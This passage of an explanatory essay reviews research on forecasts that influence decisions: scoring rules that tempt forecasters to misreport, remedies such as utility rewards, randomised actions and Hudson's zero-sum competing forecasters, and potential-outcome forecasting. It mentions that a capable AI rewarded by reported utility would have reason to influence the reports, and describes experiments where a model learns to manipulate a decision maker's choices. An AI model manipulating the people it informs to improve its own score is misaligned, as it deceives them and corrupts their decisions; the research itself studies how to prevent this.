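They also prove a broader impossibility result. If decision makers may react to forecasts in any way, essentially no ordinary scoring rule that varies with the forecast guarantees that a forecaster does best by being observationally correct, even when the target is forecast-invariant. For example, suppose an outcome has probability 0.9 under one action and 0.5 under another, and the decision maker takes the first action only if the forecast for it is 0.8. Honest forecasts lead to the second action and an expected squared error of 0.25, while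 falsely forecasting 0.8 for the first action leads to that action and an expected error of 0.1. Real decision makers don't behave this way, so the theorem is mostly useful for showing that a workable scheme must either assume something about how people decide or score forecasts in another way.

Boeken and colleagues offer one remedy of each kind. The first applies when the decision maker always takes the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast, and it rewards the forecaster with the resulting utility. If a survivor counts as 1 and a death as 0, the honest forecaster in the intensive care unit expects 0.8 and the dishonest one 0.1. This reward alone doesn't encourage precision, because forecasting a risk of 0.3 with extra care leads to the same decision as forecasting 0.2. Adding a proper score for the chosen action does encourage it, provided the score is too small to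 outweigh the smallest difference in expected utility between two actions. In the hospital that difference is 0.7, so a score of at most 0.5 is small enough.

Hudson objects that this requires the decision maker to write down a utility function, which is often difficult, and that it can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's goals or ability to report them. A very capable AI system rewarded according to reported utility would have reason to influence the reports.

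The other remedy charges the forecaster only for inaccuracy and not for unpredictability. In the example with slope 0.2, the charge would be zero for a forecast of 0.625 and about 0.001 for 0.667, so honesty would win. The person paying doesn't know the true probability but can estimate the charge from repeated outcomes. If n people with the same forecast f got the same action, and a share p̂ of them had the outcome, the estimate is

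(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. If the forecast is 0.2 and 3 of 10 patients die, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but estimates are right on average, which makes the incentive correct for any n of at least 2. The method also works for overall forecasts if a correct one exists.

It still leaves a gap in the hospital example. The honest pair of forecasts and the pair 0.9 and 0.95 both get a penalty of zero, because each is accurate for the care the doctors actually give. The forecaster no longer gains by lying about the extra care, but still has no incentive to be honest.

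Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision maker choose at random, giving every action some chance, and apply inverse propensity weighting to the scores. Honesty about every action is then the forecaster's best strategy. In the hospital example, falsely forecasting 0.95 would add 0.75², or about 0.56, to the expected penalty. However, the doctors would have to withhold effective care from some patients at random. Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions, and notes that if such actions are taken very rarely, a lot of training data is needed.

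Randomness also helps a forecaster who has to learn. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast fitted once to the resulting data is correct if every action has some chance of being taken under every forecast, the target is forecast-invariant, and the model can represent the truth. This forecast is stable and optimal when the performative risk measures only inaccuracy.

### Setting forecasters against each other

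In Hudson's own solution, two or more forecasters each give a forecast for every action. After the decision maker acts, each forecaster receives a proper score for the forecast about the chosen action, minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. Steering the decision towards a more predictable action would raise everyone's score equally, so no forecaster would gain from it. This method requires neither a stated utility function nor random actions.

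The decision maker also needs a rule for combining forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, only the most favorable forecast for each action counts, and the decision maker takes the action that then looks best. Suppose both forecasters in the intensive care unit claim that the risk with extra care is 0.95, so each earns zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 0.2, the doctors believe it and provide the care. The forecaster who switched then has an expected squared error of 0.16 and the other 0.7225, so the truthful forecaster earns the difference, about 0.56. If both start out honest and one switches to 0.95, that forecaster loses about 0.56, because the doctors still act on the other's 0.2.

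The theorem states that it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for it are true. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this. With two forecasters, the decision maker can average their forecasts instead if her preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected utility theory. She can search a long list of actions by asking for forecasts about each half, keeping the better half and repeating, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand actions.

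Forecasters again have no strict incentive to be honest about untaken actions, although very large lies can backfire. If a forecast is badly wrong about an untaken action, a rival can get that action chosen and profit from the error. By choosing randomly among good actions, a decision maker can make honesty strictly best for forecasts about all of the good actions, without ever taking a terrible one.

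The theorem depends on the assumption that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose one forecaster in the hospital is ignorant and says 0.5 for both options, the other knows the truth, and the doctors average the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the doctors provide the extra care and she beats her rival by 0.09. If she claims that patients who receive it are certain to die, the average risk is 0.75 with the care and 0.70 without it, so the doctors withhold it and she wins by 0.16. Her advantage is larger for the action her rival is more mistaken about, so she again has an incentive to influence the doctors' choice. Hudson lists differences in information as an open problem.

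Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences favored actions with higher predicted utility. The training deliberately encouraged manipulation by letting the model adjust its forecasts according to their effect on the decision.

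Without a countermeasure, the model became the most accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off early. Hudson compared this with two kinds of zero-sum training. One scored the model against a frozen copy of itself. The other produced two slightly different forecasts from the same network by randomly switching off some of its units. Both improved accuracy across all actions, and the decision maker's utility kept rising.

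In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Training it against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the incentive to manipulate. The version with two different forecasts undid the manipulation faster and left the decision maker better off than removing the incentive did, but its advantage over the exact copy was not statistically significant. The results held when the scoring rule, the decision rule or the number of forecasters changed. Because both forecasts came from one network, the experiments hardly test forecasters who know different things. Hudson calls for tests on real data.

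### Potential outcomes as a common language

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin give an argument for conditional questions that doesn't rely on incentives. They consider public services that use predictions to distribute help, and argue that predicting what will happen is usually the wrong task. Such a forecast depends on the old policy for distributing help, as does a model fitted to the school district's records. They propose forecasting two potential outcomes instead, a person's outcome with the intervention (Y¹) and without it (Y⁰).

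One example comes from research on pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. That prediction was close to Y¹, the risk with intensive care. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs Y⁰, the risk without it, which is high for these patients.

This mistake is easy to make because "high risk" can mean that a patient will do badly whatever the doctor does, or that she will do badly unless the doctor acts. A caseworker in an employment office gives up on a client if he takes the phrase in the first sense, but offers training if he takes it in the second. Zezulka and Genin criticize self-consistent forecasts on similar grounds. Someone betting on the asthmatic patients could be right by announcing a middling risk that leaves the doctors undecided and the results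 middling, even though the patients could have done better.

They also object to forecasts that steer people towards good outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a modeler understates some women's risk of unemployment so that caseworkers will offer them training. The caseworkers notice that the risk scores have shifted, become suspicious and use them differently, which undoes the benefit. Even if the steering worked, a forecast built around one goal can't help people who disagree about goals. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute between officials who want to train the neediest workers and those who want to train the workers who benefit most. Swiss data suggest that training tends to help high-risk workers more, so both sides could support much the same policy, but an ordinary risk score would not show this. This is the practical argument for a model that serves many objectives, which Kim and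 Perdomo pursue through omniprediction.

Zezulka and Genin's proposal assumes something much like forecast-invariance, that reporting Y⁰ and Y¹ doesn't change them. They think this is usually realistic if the person who decides on the treatment doesn't also deliver it, and if nobody alarms the patient with the numbers. A doctor who both reads the forecast and treats the patient might relax after seeing a good prognosis. Estimating both outcomes is also harder than estimating one, and the methods need records in which no hidden factor influences both the treatment and the result. Critics they cite conclude that ordinary forecasts are often preferable. Zezulka and Genin reply that in other researchers' case studies, targeting help by its predicted effect usually works better.

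### Conditional forecasts and response models

A conditional forecast for someone with features x is the same list of numbers as a response model's output, but the two differ in where the numbers come from and what reason we have to believe them.

A response model trained with POI-Boost gets its guarantee from a randomised trial, so errors about unpopular options are as easy to detect as errors about popular ones. The model also has no payment to maximize when someone consults it. But it needs many similar people and a trial that covers them. A health ministry facing a new virus cannot run a trial on many similar countries, but it can ask an expert what will happen with and without distancing.

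The expert's answer may draw on knowledge that isn't in any dataset, in which case incentives, rather than a trial, have to make the forecast accurate. Incentives work well for the action taken after the forecast but poorly for the other actions, unless the decision maker randomises or the forecasters are well matched. This is a problem for users who disagree about which action is best. For example, a district where tutoring costs more than usual needs to know the graduation rate both with and without tutoring, but a forecaster who only has to be right about the chosen option may get the other rate badly wrong.
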